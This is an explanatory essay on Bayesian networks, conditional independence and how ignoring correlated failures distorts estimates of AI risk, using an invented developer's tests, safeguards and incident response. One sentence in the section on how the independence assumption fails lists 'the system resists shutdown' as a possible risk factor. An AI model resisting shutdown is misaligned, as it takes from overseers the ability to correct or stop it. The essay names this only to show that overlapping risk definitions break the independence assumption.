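# Conditional independence in Bayesian networks and the modelling of correlated AI risk factors

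## What is a Bayesian network?

A Bayesian network compactly describes the probability of each combination of several uncertain events. It consists of a directed graph without cycles and a set of probability tables. In the graph, each node stands for a variable, arrows connect some of the nodes, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Each variable has a table that lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete combination of events.

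Analysts use Bayesian networks in medical diagnosis, fault detection, actuarial work and intelligence analysis. More recently, some have used them to estimate the risks of advanced AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists them among five research traditions that this work draws on. It gives the example of a cyberattack in several stages, where a later stage can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Simpler models often treat such stages as independent or nearly so, while a network can represent this dependence with an arrow. The paper also notes that computation becomes heavy as a network grows, and that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for the tables.

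The tables stay small because of an assumption about which variables are irrelevant to which others. Stating this assumption exactly requires a few terms from probability theory.

### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all occur. When two fair dice are rolled, for example, the joint probability of a three on the first and a three on the second is 1/36. The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken by itself, and it can be found by adding up joint probabilities. Two dice can match in six ways (two ones, two twos and so on), each with probability 1/36, so the marginal probability of a match is 6/36, or 1/6. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who named Bayesian networks, works through this case in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Causality*.

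The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A once B has occurred. It equals the joint probability of A and B divided by the marginal probability of B. For example, when two fair dice are rolled, the first shows a higher number than the second with probability 5/12. If the first die shows a six, this probability rises to 5/6, and if it shows a one, it drops to zero. The six conditional probabilities, one for each face of the first die, average to 5/12.

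We can also use conditional probabilities to reason from an effect back to its cause, by Bayes's rule: P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect). Pearl's example is a burglar alarm that goes off in 95% of attempted burglaries and on 1% of nights without one. If the probability of an attempted burglary at a house on a given night is 0.01%, a ringing alarm raises it nearly a hundredfold, to about 0.94%.

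Two events are independent if learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Two fair dice match with probability 1/6, and the probability is still 1/6 after the first die lands on three. The joint probability of two events equals the product of their marginal probabilities exactly when the events are independent, so the probability that the first die shows three and the dice match is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

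Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they are independent once the third is known. Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Each toss has a 0.75 probability of heads. The probability that both are heads is 0.625 (half of 0.25, plus half of 1), which is more than 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the tosses are dependent. A first head raises the probability of a second from 0.75 to 0.83 because it is evidence for the two-headed coin. But the tosses are independent given the coin, because once the person knows which coin they drew, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin, whatever the result of the first.

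### The graph, the tables and the factorisation

In a Bayesian network, the parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow pointing into it. Its descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards.

Pearl's standard illustration has five variables. Season has no parents. It influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on, so it is the only parent of those two variables. Rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, so they are the parents of wetness. Wetness is the only parent of slipperiness, since a wet pavement may be slippery. The probability table for a variable with two parents needs one line for each combination of their values. In a similar example about a lawn, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on AI risk models, puts the probability of wet grass at 0.99 with both rain and sprinkler,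 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither.

To see how the tables combine, start from a rule that holds for any set of variables in any order. The joint probability of x1, x2, …, xn equals P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) and so on, each variable conditional on all those before it. This chain rule assumes nothing. It also saves nothing, since the last factor requires a probability for every combination of all the other variables. The saving comes from crossing out, in each factor, every earlier variable that is not a parent. What remains is the factorisation that defines the network:

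P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

In the pavement example, the joint probability is P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the other variables, a full joint table has 64 entries, of which 63 are free because the entries must add up to 1. The five smaller tables need 17 free numbers in total. The gap widens quickly as variables are added, since a full joint table for thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries.

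Deleting season from the last factor is a claim about the world: if the pavement is known to be wet, the time of year makes no difference to the risk of slipping. The missing arrows in a network therefore represent its claims. In most risk models, a person draws the arrows by judgement. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) instead used an algorithm to look for the arrows in data from a German survey of 1,506 people about AI, with some restrictions on their direction.

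In general, each variable in a Bayesian network is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. This is called the local Markov condition, and a probability distribution factorises along a graph exactly when it meets this condition. Descendants are excluded because effects carry information about their causes. For example, someone who already knows the season will still think rain more likely after seeing a wet pavement. If a variable has no parents, the condition makes it unconditionally independent of its non-descendants.

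### Chains, forks and colliders

The local Markov condition covers one variable and its parents at a time. Checking whether two variables in a large graph are independent, given some others, requires tracing the paths between them, and every path is built from three patterns.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, X influences Y only through Z, so conditioning on Z removes the dependence between X and Y. Suppose a clerk copies a digit, zero or one, from a form, and a second clerk copies the copy, each making a mistake one time in ten. If the original was equally likely to be either digit, the final digit matches it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the two are dependent. But once we know the first copy, the original doesn't help us predict the final digit, which matches the first copy with probability 0.9 whatever the original was.

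In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. The coin from the bag is a common cause of the two tosses, and the season is a common cause of rain and the sprinkler's use. Here too, X and Y are dependent until we condition on Z. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that a fork and a chain running in either direction imply the same independence. Data about which variables move together therefore cannot alone settle whether X influences Y through Z or Z influences both.

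The collider, X → Z ← Y, behaves the opposite way, because conditioning on the common effect Z creates a dependence between causes that had none. For example, two dice are independent, but if their total is known to be seven and the first die shows three, the second must show four. Conditioning on something further downstream can also create a dependence. If rain and a sprinkler can each wet the pavement, then learning that the pavement is slippery makes them rival explanations, since slipperiness is evidence of wetness. AI researchers call this explaining away, because confirming one cause makes the other less likely. Statisticians call it Berkson's paradox or selection bias. In Pearl's example, a graduate school admits students for high grades or for musical talent, so the two traits correlate negatively among its students, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

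The rule that combines the three patterns is called d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them.

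In the pavement network, two paths connect rain and sprinkler, one through season and one through wetness. Conditioning on season blocks the first path, because season is the middle of a fork. The second is already blocked, because wetness is a collider and nothing is known about it. Rain and sprinkler are therefore independent given the season. Learning that the pavement is slippery opens the path through wetness, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider.

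D-separation guarantees independence, but a lack of d-separation does not guarantee dependence. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, a 1988 conference paper that went online in 2013, proved that if Z separates X from Y in the graph, X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph, whatever the numbers in the tables. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, another paper from the late 1980s, added an algorithm that finds all such independencies in time proportional to the number of arrows. They also set out the converse, that where the graph does not separate two variables, at least one choice of numbers makes them dependent. In practice almost any choice will, though the influences along two paths can cancel exactly. An arrow therefore permits a dependence without requiring it. A superfluous arrow gives the modeller extra numbers to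 estimate, while a missing one can make the result wrong.

### Where the formalism came from

Graphs of this kind were in use before the term "Bayesian network" existed. Geiger and colleagues trace their use to genetics in the 1930s, economics in the 1960s and decision analysis around 1980. Pearl coined the term in *Bayesian Networks* (1985), a paper for the Cognitive Science Society on how people reason from evidence. The paper already contained the product formula and an account of blocked paths.

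Pearl observed that people quickly and reliably estimate how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, but struggle to estimate the probability that many propositions all hold at once. Someone who hesitates to put a number on P(A | B) will often readily say whether A and B are dependent given C. Pearl concluded that human knowledge consists of small local relations between a few propositions, and he built a formalism that takes these relations as input. He chose the word "Bayesian" partly to stress that the inputs are subjective. In a risk model that relies on expert opinion, both the numbers and the missing arrows are subjective judgements, and experts may find these judgements easy to make but still get them wrong.

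### Three risk factors without arrows between them

The running example concerns an AI developer that releases a new system. Both the story and its numbers are invented, chosen for easy arithmetic, and estimate nothing about any real company. Three things can go wrong:

- pre-release tests miss a dangerous capability;
- safeguards fail after release;
- the response to an incident comes too late.

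Each of the three failures has a marginal probability of 0.10. Harm occurs only if all three happen, because success at any one point would prevent it.

The network has four nodes, with an arrow from each of the three factors to harm. There are no other arrows, so no factor points to another and the factors share no parent. The table for each factor contains one number, 0.10. The table for harm has eight rows, one for each combination of the factors. The probability of harm is 1 in the row where all three factors occur and 0 in the other seven.

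The factors have no parents and are not descendants of one another, so the local Markov condition makes them independent outright. If the tests have missed a capability, the probability that the safeguards fail is still 0.10. The factorisation then gives

P(harm) = 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. This is an all-of risk, a harm that occurs only if every listed factor occurs. With the same three factors one can also ask about an any-of risk, a harm that occurs if at least one of them does. The probability that none occurs is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.729, which leaves 0.271 for at least one. In full, the network gives 0.729 to none of the factors, 0.243 to exactly one, 0.027 to exactly two and 0.001 to all three.

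The example also shows how selecting cases by a collider can distort evidence. Suppose the developer makes a log entry whenever at least one of the three things goes wrong. An entry is a collider because it is a common effect of all three. Among the entries, the tests missed a capability in 0.10 / 0.271, or about 37% of cases. Among entries where the safeguards failed, the figure is only 10%, because the safeguard failure already accounts for the entry. An analyst with only the log would find the two failures negatively correlated, although they are independent in this network.

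Three yes-or-no factors have eight possible combinations, so their joint distribution takes seven free numbers. The story gives three of these, the marginal probabilities. The other four are the probabilities that each of the three pairs occurs together and that all three factors do, and nobody in the story estimated them. The missing arrows make the factors independent, which fixes these probabilities at 0.01 for each pair and 0.001 for all three, but other values would fit the same marginal probabilities.

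## Why are variables treated as independent given their parents, and when does that fail?

A modeller who wants to assume no independence can draw every arrow that fits in a graph without cycles. In the running example, the modeller would draw an arrow from the tests to the safeguards, and arrows from both of these to the incident response. The table for the tests then contains one number, the table for the safeguards two and the table for the response four, for a total of seven. The joint distribution of three yes-or-no factors also has seven free numbers, so with suitable values this graph can represent any joint distribution of the three. The modeller assumes independence only by removing an arrow. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, compares this to simplifying a model by setting one of its parameters to zero.

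### Multiplying conditional and marginal probabilities

Multiplying probabilities does not by itself assume independence. By the chain rule, the probability that all three factors occur is always

P(tests miss) × P(safeguards fail | tests miss) × P(response late | tests miss and safeguards fail)

Suppose an expert thinks that a missed capability has probability 0.10, that it raises the probability of a safeguard failure to 0.30, and that the two together raise the probability of a late response to 0.50. The probability that all three occur is then 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015. All three marginal probabilities can still be 0.10. For safeguard failure, this only requires a probability of 0.078 when no capability has been missed. Multiplying the three marginal probabilities gives 0.001, which would be correct if the factors were independent, but this expert thinks they are not.

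Both calculations multiply three numbers, but they differ in whether the expert estimated how likely a safeguard failure is overall or how likely it is given that the tests have missed something. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. Such a product needs no independence assumption, provided that the person estimating each probability supposes the earlier premises are true. Someone who is asked for a conditional probability but gives the marginal one brings the assumption back without noticing.

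### The practical case for leaving arrows out

Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so their full joint table needs 1,048,575 free numbers. If each variable has at most three parents, its table has at most eight rows with one free number each, so the network needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers. An expert who supplied one number a minute for eight hours every day would need almost six years to fill in the joint table, but less than three hours for the network.

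The probabilities also become easier to estimate. Each entry in a full joint table is the probability of one exact combination of twenty outcomes, and most of these probabilities are smaller than one in a million. Few people can tell such numbers apart, which is part of why Pearl built the formalism on small local judgements. Estimating the entries from data is also difficult, because 10,000 recorded cases leave at least 99% of the combinations without an example. The same cases would give a table with eight rows an average of 1,250 cases per row.

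Conditional independence also reduces computation. Suppose the twenty variables form a chain, each influencing only the next. Finding the probability of the last one from the joint table requires adding up 524,288 entries. A program can instead work along the chain, computing the probability of each variable from that of the one before, which takes nineteen steps with two multiplications each. The saving shrinks as the graph becomes more densely connected, and in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

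Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a variable's probability table, so a yes-or-no variable with ten such parents needs 1,024 probabilities. Modellers therefore have a strong incentive to leave parents out. The graph doesn't show whether an arrow is missing because the modellers believed there was no direct dependence or only because the experts were unwilling to answer more questions.

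How many arrows a modeller can safely leave out depends on the order of the variables. In the running example, the three factors come first and harm comes last, and the tables need 3 + 8 = 11 numbers. The chain rule also works with harm first, but the factors are dependent once harm is known, so this order needs every possible arrow and 15 numbers, as many as the joint table. Graphs that run from causes to effects tend to need fewer arrows, and philosophers have tried to explain why.

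### The causal case

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to this principle, if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause. This cause makes each event more likely, and the two events are independent both when it is present and when it is absent. Philosophers say that the common cause screens off one event from the other.

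The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, which gives each a marginal probability of 0.17. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 88%, because sometimes both fall ill on the same night for unrelated reasons.

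The causal Markov condition extends this idea to whole graphs. It is the local Markov condition with the arrows read as direct causation, so once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. Reichenbach's principle follows by d-separation. If two variables are correlated, some path between them is open, and if neither variable causes the other along that path, the path must pass through a common cause.

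Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the causal Markov condition holds if the value of each variable is fixed by its parents together with an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. A variable's error term stands for all the influences on it that the graph leaves out. In the running example, the error term for the tests might include a tester's illness, and the one for the safeguards might include a software bug, which are plausibly unrelated. But if the company rushed the release, the rush belongs in both error terms, so they are no longer independent.

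Modellers rule out such cases by assuming causal sufficiency. A set of variables is causally sufficient if no variable outside the set directly causes two variables inside it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the theorem cannot serve as an independent proof of Reichenbach's principle. Anyone who infers that the error terms are independent because they have no causal connection is already relying on much the same principle. The theorem is still useful because it replaces an abstract assumption with a question modellers can try to answer, namely whether anything outside the graph directly influences two of the variables in it.

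Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as resting on two bridge principles. One lets us infer causal connections from correlations, and the other the absence of connections from the absence of correlations. Scientists with plenty of data can start from the correlations. Risk modellers usually have to use the first principle in reverse, concluding that two factors are uncorrelated because they see no causal connection between them. This conclusion is unreliable if they haven't searched thoroughly for connections.

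### How the assumption fails

The most familiar failure is an omitted common cause. *Independence Assumptions*, a set of forecasting course notes by Denain, Steinhardt and Shah, describes an exercise in which students estimated the probability that Steinhardt would eat cereal the next day and the probability that he would eat it at least once in the next week. One student answered 5% and 10%. If the days were independent, a 5% chance each day would give about a 30% chance for the week. The 10% answer makes sense if the student was unsure whether Steinhardt likes cereal at all, because whether he likes it affects all seven days.

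The notes also attribute two famous errors partly to models that left out dependence between variables. In a simple model of the 2016 US presidential election, a forecaster averages the polls in each state, adds a separate random error for each state and simulates the result many times. Hillary Clinton, who lost, wins more than 99% of the simulations. Allowing larger errors within each state doesn't change this, because errors in different states still tend to cancel. They stop cancelling if polls across the country miss the same kind of voter.

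Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled risky mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, with the junior layers absorbing losses first. The senior layers seemed safe because the banks' calculations treated defaults as independent, or nearly so. When house prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at once.

Including a common cause in the model may not make its effects conditionally independent if the modeller defines it too coarsely. Suppose two ferry companies each cancel 10% of sailings in a strong breeze and 50% in a gale, and decide independently once the wind speed is known. If the model records only "windy" or "calm", their cancellations are no longer independent given the recorded value. If half of all windy days have gales and the rest have strong breezes, each company cancels 30% of its sailings on windy days. The chance that both cancel on a windy day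 is 13%, not the 9% that independence would give. The same problem arises when two events share two common causes and the model includes only one.

Independence given parents can also fail because variables overlap in meaning. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dart lands at random on a board where region A lies wholly inside region B. Every dart that hits A also hits B, so the two events are correlated. This correlation comes from how the regions are drawn, and no earlier cause screens it off. A list of AI risk factors could easily include "the developer loses control of the system" and "the system resists shutdown" as separate entries. If some incidents count as both, the mistake in treating the entries as independent comes from how they are defined, and looking for hidden causes will not fix it.

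Selection is a problem when the variables in the model affect which cases people observe. In the developer's incident log, for example, missed capabilities and safeguard failures each appear in about 37% of entries. If they were independent, both would appear in 13.6% of entries, but they appear together in only 3.7%. An expert who learns from published incidents sees a similarly selected sample. The remedy is to add a variable for whether a case gets recorded and make the factors its parents.

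A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, so it can't represent feedback directly. For example, a late response to an incident may lead a company to improve its tests, and better tests may reduce the number of incidents that need a response. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate copy for every period, with arrows running only forwards in time. If each of the three factors depends on all three factors in the previous quarter, a model of one year has twelve variables and needs 3 + 9 × 8 = 75 numbers. Combining the quarters reduces the model to three variables but hides the dependence between quarters.

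### Sober and the Venetian sea level

Some philosophers doubt Reichenbach's principle even when no variable has been omitted. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices, and the principle of the common cause* (2001), Elliott Sober argued that two quantities will be correlated whenever both rise over time, even if they have no causal connection. His example covers eight years in which the sea level in Venice rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread in Britain rises from 4 to 20, in arbitrary units. Each is above its average in four of the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in two years, but they are above average in the same four. Sober thought it implausible that a common cause explained this correlation.

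One reply is that the example contains no correlation in the relevant sense. The frequency of an event is a good estimate of its probability if the cases are like repeated draws from the same urn. Successive years are not like that, since a high sea level this year makes a high one next year likely. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause* recounts how the economist Kevin Hoover used this distinction to defend the principle, arguing that the sample shows an association but not a correlation in an underlying probability distribution. However, this defence could also exclude Reichenbach's theatre troupe, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

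Mixing two populations can create a correlation that neither has by itself, and Daniel Steel built a model in which early and late years are two such populations. He concluded that the correlation is genuine and Sober's counterexample stands, but that the principle of the common cause shouldn't be applied to data with a trend. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems both with attempts to explain away the example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and proposed a revised principle.

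San Pedro pointed out that the year screens off the correlation. Both quantities are above average in each of the later four years and in none of the earlier four, so once the year is known, learning one adds nothing about the other. He drew on a theorem by Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó that adding new events to a probability model can give any finite set of correlations common causes in the formal sense. But San Pedro could not see how a date could be a cause, and the theorem does not guarantee that the added events correspond to anything physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also warns that an event can meet Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

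You can calculate a probability without deciding whether the year counts as a cause in Sober's example. Suppose each factor in the running example has a probability of 0.05 in the first half of a period and 0.15 in the second, and the factors are independent within each half. If a release is equally likely to fall in either half, each marginal probability is 0.10, as before. The probability that all three occur is the average of 0.05³ and 0.15³, or 0.00175, but multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.001. Adding the date as a parent of all three factors corrects the error.

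### Cartwright's factory

Nancy Cartwright objected that a common cause may fail to screen off its effects from each other even if the model includes it and describes it exactly. She imagined a factory whose process produces a chemical with probability 0.8, by a genuinely random mechanism, and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Given that the process is running, the chemical and the pollutant each appear with probability 0.8. They also appear together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Neither causes the other, and there is no further cause to add, because the outcome is random.

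Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. This is a good answer if the causal Markov condition is an empirical generalisation, but not if the condition is supposed to follow from the concept of causation. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) defended the stronger view, arguing that the condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so nobody can give up one without the other.

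After Cartwright criticised this argument, Woodward (2004), again with Hausman, conceded that it had gaps and reconstructed it. They also questioned her claim that the condition typically fails when a random process has by-products. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) added that violations of the condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, called their proof invalid and argued that it rests on the premise that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, rather than on their stated premise that causes can be used to manipulate effects.

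More recent work tries to model such cases. *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (2020) treats the link between the chemical and the pollutant as a special non-causal dependence that begins once the common cause occurs. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* argues that medicine sometimes needs causal models that violate the Markov condition, and that such models are mathematically tractable.

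A Bayesian network can still give the right probabilities for the factory. A modeller can draw an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant and give the pollutant a probability of 1 if the chemical is present and 0 if it is absent. The network then gives 0.8 for both. But the arrow is false as a causal claim, since neutralising the chemical after production would not remove the pollutant.

### Dawid's warning about two readings of one graph

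The statistician Philip Dawid warned about this gap between probability and causation in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), whose title refers to directed acyclic graphs. He noted that such graphs seem to offer a way to draw causal conclusions from conditional independences in observational data, but he thought this practice needed more justification than it usually gets. The meaning of the arrows has to be specified. They may encode independences alone, or they may also describe what would happen if someone intervened, and the second reading requires assumptions that the first does not.

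An arrow in a Bayesian network can be useful for prediction without being causal. For example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. A graph with only these two variables and an arrow from the barometer to the storm can represent their joint distribution perfectly, which makes it useful for forecasting. But anyone who reads the arrow causally will wrongly predict that pushing the needle down by hand makes a storm more likely.

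The same confusion can affect a risk model. Suppose the safeguards fail with probability 0.30 when the tests miss a capability and 0.078 when they don't, as the expert above believed. An arrow from tests to safeguards represents these probabilities correctly. If the arrow is causal, perfect tests would lower the rate of safeguard failures from 10% to 7.8%, but if the two failures are correlated only because rushed releases cause both, the rate would stay at 10%. The probability tables are identical in the two cases, so a regulator can't tell from them which one is true.

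Pearl, whose work did most to popularise causal graphs, sees less difference between the two approaches. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) found a framework that Dawid had since built on statistical decision theory to be compatible with causal graphs in many respects. The two sides disagree about how to state and justify causal assumptions, but neither holds that the independences alone are enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

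### Which problems matter for expert judgement

Cartwright's objection matters least for a risk model built from expert opinion. Such a model needs the right joint probabilities, and an extra arrow can supply them even if the underlying process is random. Her example is still a practical warning that two entries on a list of risks may be by-products of one event. For example, thieves who steal an AI system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) may escape both the developer's safeguards and its monitoring. A model that lists the loss of safeguards and the loss of monitoring as separate failures needs an arrow between them or a shared parent.

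Sober's example matters more in practice. Experts often estimate risks over a decade or more, during which capabilities, investment and regulation all change. A single probability for the whole period averages over these changes, and multiplying several such averages ignores the shared trend. Dawid's warning matters little for estimating the total risk, but it is decisive if someone uses the same graph to estimate how much a policy would reduce that risk.

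Omitted common causes are the most serious problem, because experts have few means of detecting them. An insurer with thousands of claims can count how often two kinds of loss coincide, but no such record exists for harms that have never happened. Experts then leave out an arrow because they believe that nothing important connects the factors.

The missing arrows are also harder to justify by appeal to causes when the probabilities come from experts. Reichenbach's principle concerns objective probabilities, whereas an expert's probabilities also reflect ignorance. Suppose an expert doesn't know whether current safety methods work on more capable systems. If she learned that the tests had missed a dangerous capability, she would have evidence that the methods don't work, and so would think the safeguards more likely to fail. The two failures therefore can't be independent under her probabilities,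 even if one team runs the tests, another builds the safeguards and neither influences the other's work.

A modeller can check for this dependence by asking an expert whether the probability that the safeguards fail is still 0.10 if the tests have missed a dangerous capability. An expert who answers 0.30 has rejected the independence that the missing arrow implies. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, so at one question a minute this check takes a little over three hours. Checking pairs can't establish that all the factors are independent, because factors may be independent in pairs and still be dependent as a group. In the running example, even if each pair occurs together with probability exactly 0.01, the probability that all three occur can be anything from 0 to 0.01.

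## How far off is a risk estimate that ignores correlation?

Correlation measures how far two events depart from independence, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two events that each have probability p, it equals the excess of their joint probability over p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives the probability that both occur if their correlation is r:

P(both) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

An analyst who assumes independence keeps only the first term. Dividing the whole expression by p² shows how many times too low the resulting estimate is:

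error factor = 1 + r(1 − p)/p

Suppose that in the running example a missed capability and a safeguard failure have a correlation of 1/9, or about 0.11. Each has probability 0.10, so both terms of the sum are 0.01 and the joint probability is 0.02, twice the independent value. If each failure had probability 0.01 instead, the same correlation would give a joint probability of 0.0012, which is 12 times the independent value of 0.0001.

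The relative error grows as the events become rarer. The probability of the second event given the first is p + r(1 − p). With r = 0.11, this is 0.20 when p is 0.10 and 0.12 when p is 0.01. It never falls below r, however rare the events are, whereas under independence it equals p. Even a correlation as low as 0.11 therefore means that at least 11% of the cases with one failure also have the other, including when each failure occurs only once in a thousand releases.

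Backups therefore reduce risk by less than an estimate that assumes independence would suggest. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, and a developer adds a second one that is equally reliable, both fail once in 10,000 cases if the failures are independent, a hundredfold improvement. With a correlation of 1/9, both fail about once in 830 cases, so the second safeguard reduces the risk only about eightfold.

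For events with different probabilities p1 and p2 and correlation r, the joint probability is p1p2 plus r times the square root of p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2). Li (2026) uses this identity in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* to study AI systems that work in stages. Unequal probabilities also limit how large the correlation can be. An event with probability 0.10 and one with probability 0.01 can have a correlation of at most 0.30, which they reach if the rarer event never occurs without the other. So a low correlation doesn't always mean weak dependence. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that when AI agents fail at different rates, measures of this kind can even rank a less dependent pair above a more dependent one.

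### All-of and any-of risks

Positive correlation raises an all-of risk and lowers an any-of risk. Suppose that out of 1,000 releases, 100 have a missed capability and 100 have a safeguard failure. If the failures are independent, they coincide in about 10 releases, and 190 releases have at least one of them. If they coincide in 20, only 180 releases have at least one, so the probability of at least one failure is 0.18 rather than 0.19. The number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second more of them occur in the same releases.

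Negative correlation spreads the failures over more releases, which reverses both effects. The correlation could be negative if the same staff work on the tests and the safeguards, so that neglecting one leaves more time for the other. With a correlation of −1/9, the two failures never coincide, so the all-of risk is zero and the any-of risk is 0.20. The correlation can't be any lower at these probabilities, because the joint probability can't be negative.

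The absolute error is the same for both kinds of risk, but the relative error differs greatly. The table below compares independent events with events whose correlation is 1/9.

| Probability of each event | Both, if independent | Both, if r = 1/9 | At least one, if independent | At least one, if r = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.75 | 0.722 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
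| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0199 | 0.0188 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000112 | 0.001999 | 0.001888 |

In the last row, assuming independence makes the all-of risk 112 times too low but the any-of risk only about 6% too high.

Reliability engineers know this rule from series and parallel systems. A series system fails if any component fails, while a parallel system fails only if all of them do. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis*, note that for two components, the errors in the estimated reliability of the two systems always have opposite signs. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this to AI agents. When the agents' failures are positively correlated, assuming independence overestimates the risk if every agent in a chain has to succeed, and underestimates it if one agent is there to catch another's mistakes.

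Some harms fall between the two cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a system of three agents that works if at least two do a task correctly, which each does with probability 0.61. If the agents are independent, the system fails with probability 0.338. With a joint distribution that matches the correlation they measured between copies of one model, the probability is about 0.37. Dependence raises the failure probability here, but can lower it when the agents are less reliable. If each agent failed with probability 0.60, the system would fail with probability 0.648 under independence and 0.60 if all three always failed together.

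### More than two events

With three or more events, positive correlation between every pair does not determine whether an estimate that assumes independence is too high or too low. Suppose each pair of factors in the running example has a correlation of 1/9, so that both occur with probability 0.02. The probability that all three occur can then be anything from 0 to 0.02, so the independent estimate of 0.001 could be too high or up to 20 times too low. The probability that at least one occurs is between 0.24 and 0.26, so here the independent estimate of 0.271 is too high.

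Li shows that assuming independence can make an estimate of the any-of risk either too high or too low. He constructs two distributions of three events in which each event has probability 0.5 and each pair has a correlation of 0.08. If the events were independent, the probability of at least one occurring would be 0.875, and the probability of all three occurring would be 0.125. These probabilities are actually 0.73 and 0.04 in the first distribution, and 0.96 and 0.27 in the second. So when pairs of events are positively correlated, the any-of and all-of risks can both be lower than independence implies, or both be higher.

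A stronger condition, positive orthant dependence, restores the rule. It has two parts, and *Association and other forms of positive dependence for Feller evolution systems* (2018) requires both. For yes-or-no factors, they are:

- for every group of factors, the probability that all of them occur is at least the product of their probabilities;
- for every group of factors, the probability that none of them occurs is at least the product of the probabilities that each does not.

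The first part ensures that assuming independence doesn't overstate an all-of risk, and the second ensures that it doesn't understate an any-of risk. Each of Li's distributions satisfies only one part. For two events, each part implies the other, so a positive correlation is enough. If both inequalities are reversed, the factors have negative orthant dependence and both errors change sign.

A modeller can often justify the condition without estimating the joint distribution. It holds, for example, if a shared circumstance makes every factor more likely and the factors are otherwise independent, but it may fail if the circumstance makes some factors more likely and others less likely. A rushed release might weaken the tests and the safeguards but also put the incident team on alert.

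Even when the direction of the error is clear, knowing the pairwise correlations may not be enough to determine its size. Shah and Steinhardt give the mortgage losses of 2008 as an example in *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)*. The banks did model correlation, but in a way that made simultaneous extreme losses almost impossible. In the notes' simulation of mortgages with a correlation of 0.2, a portfolio is unlikely to fall below 50% or 60% of its value under a model like the banks', but it can fall to 30% under a model that allows joint extremes.

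### Dependence between estimates

So far the probabilities have been known and the events have been dependent. An analyst's estimates can also depend on one another, so that if one probability is too low, the others probably are too. This can happen even if the events themselves are independent.

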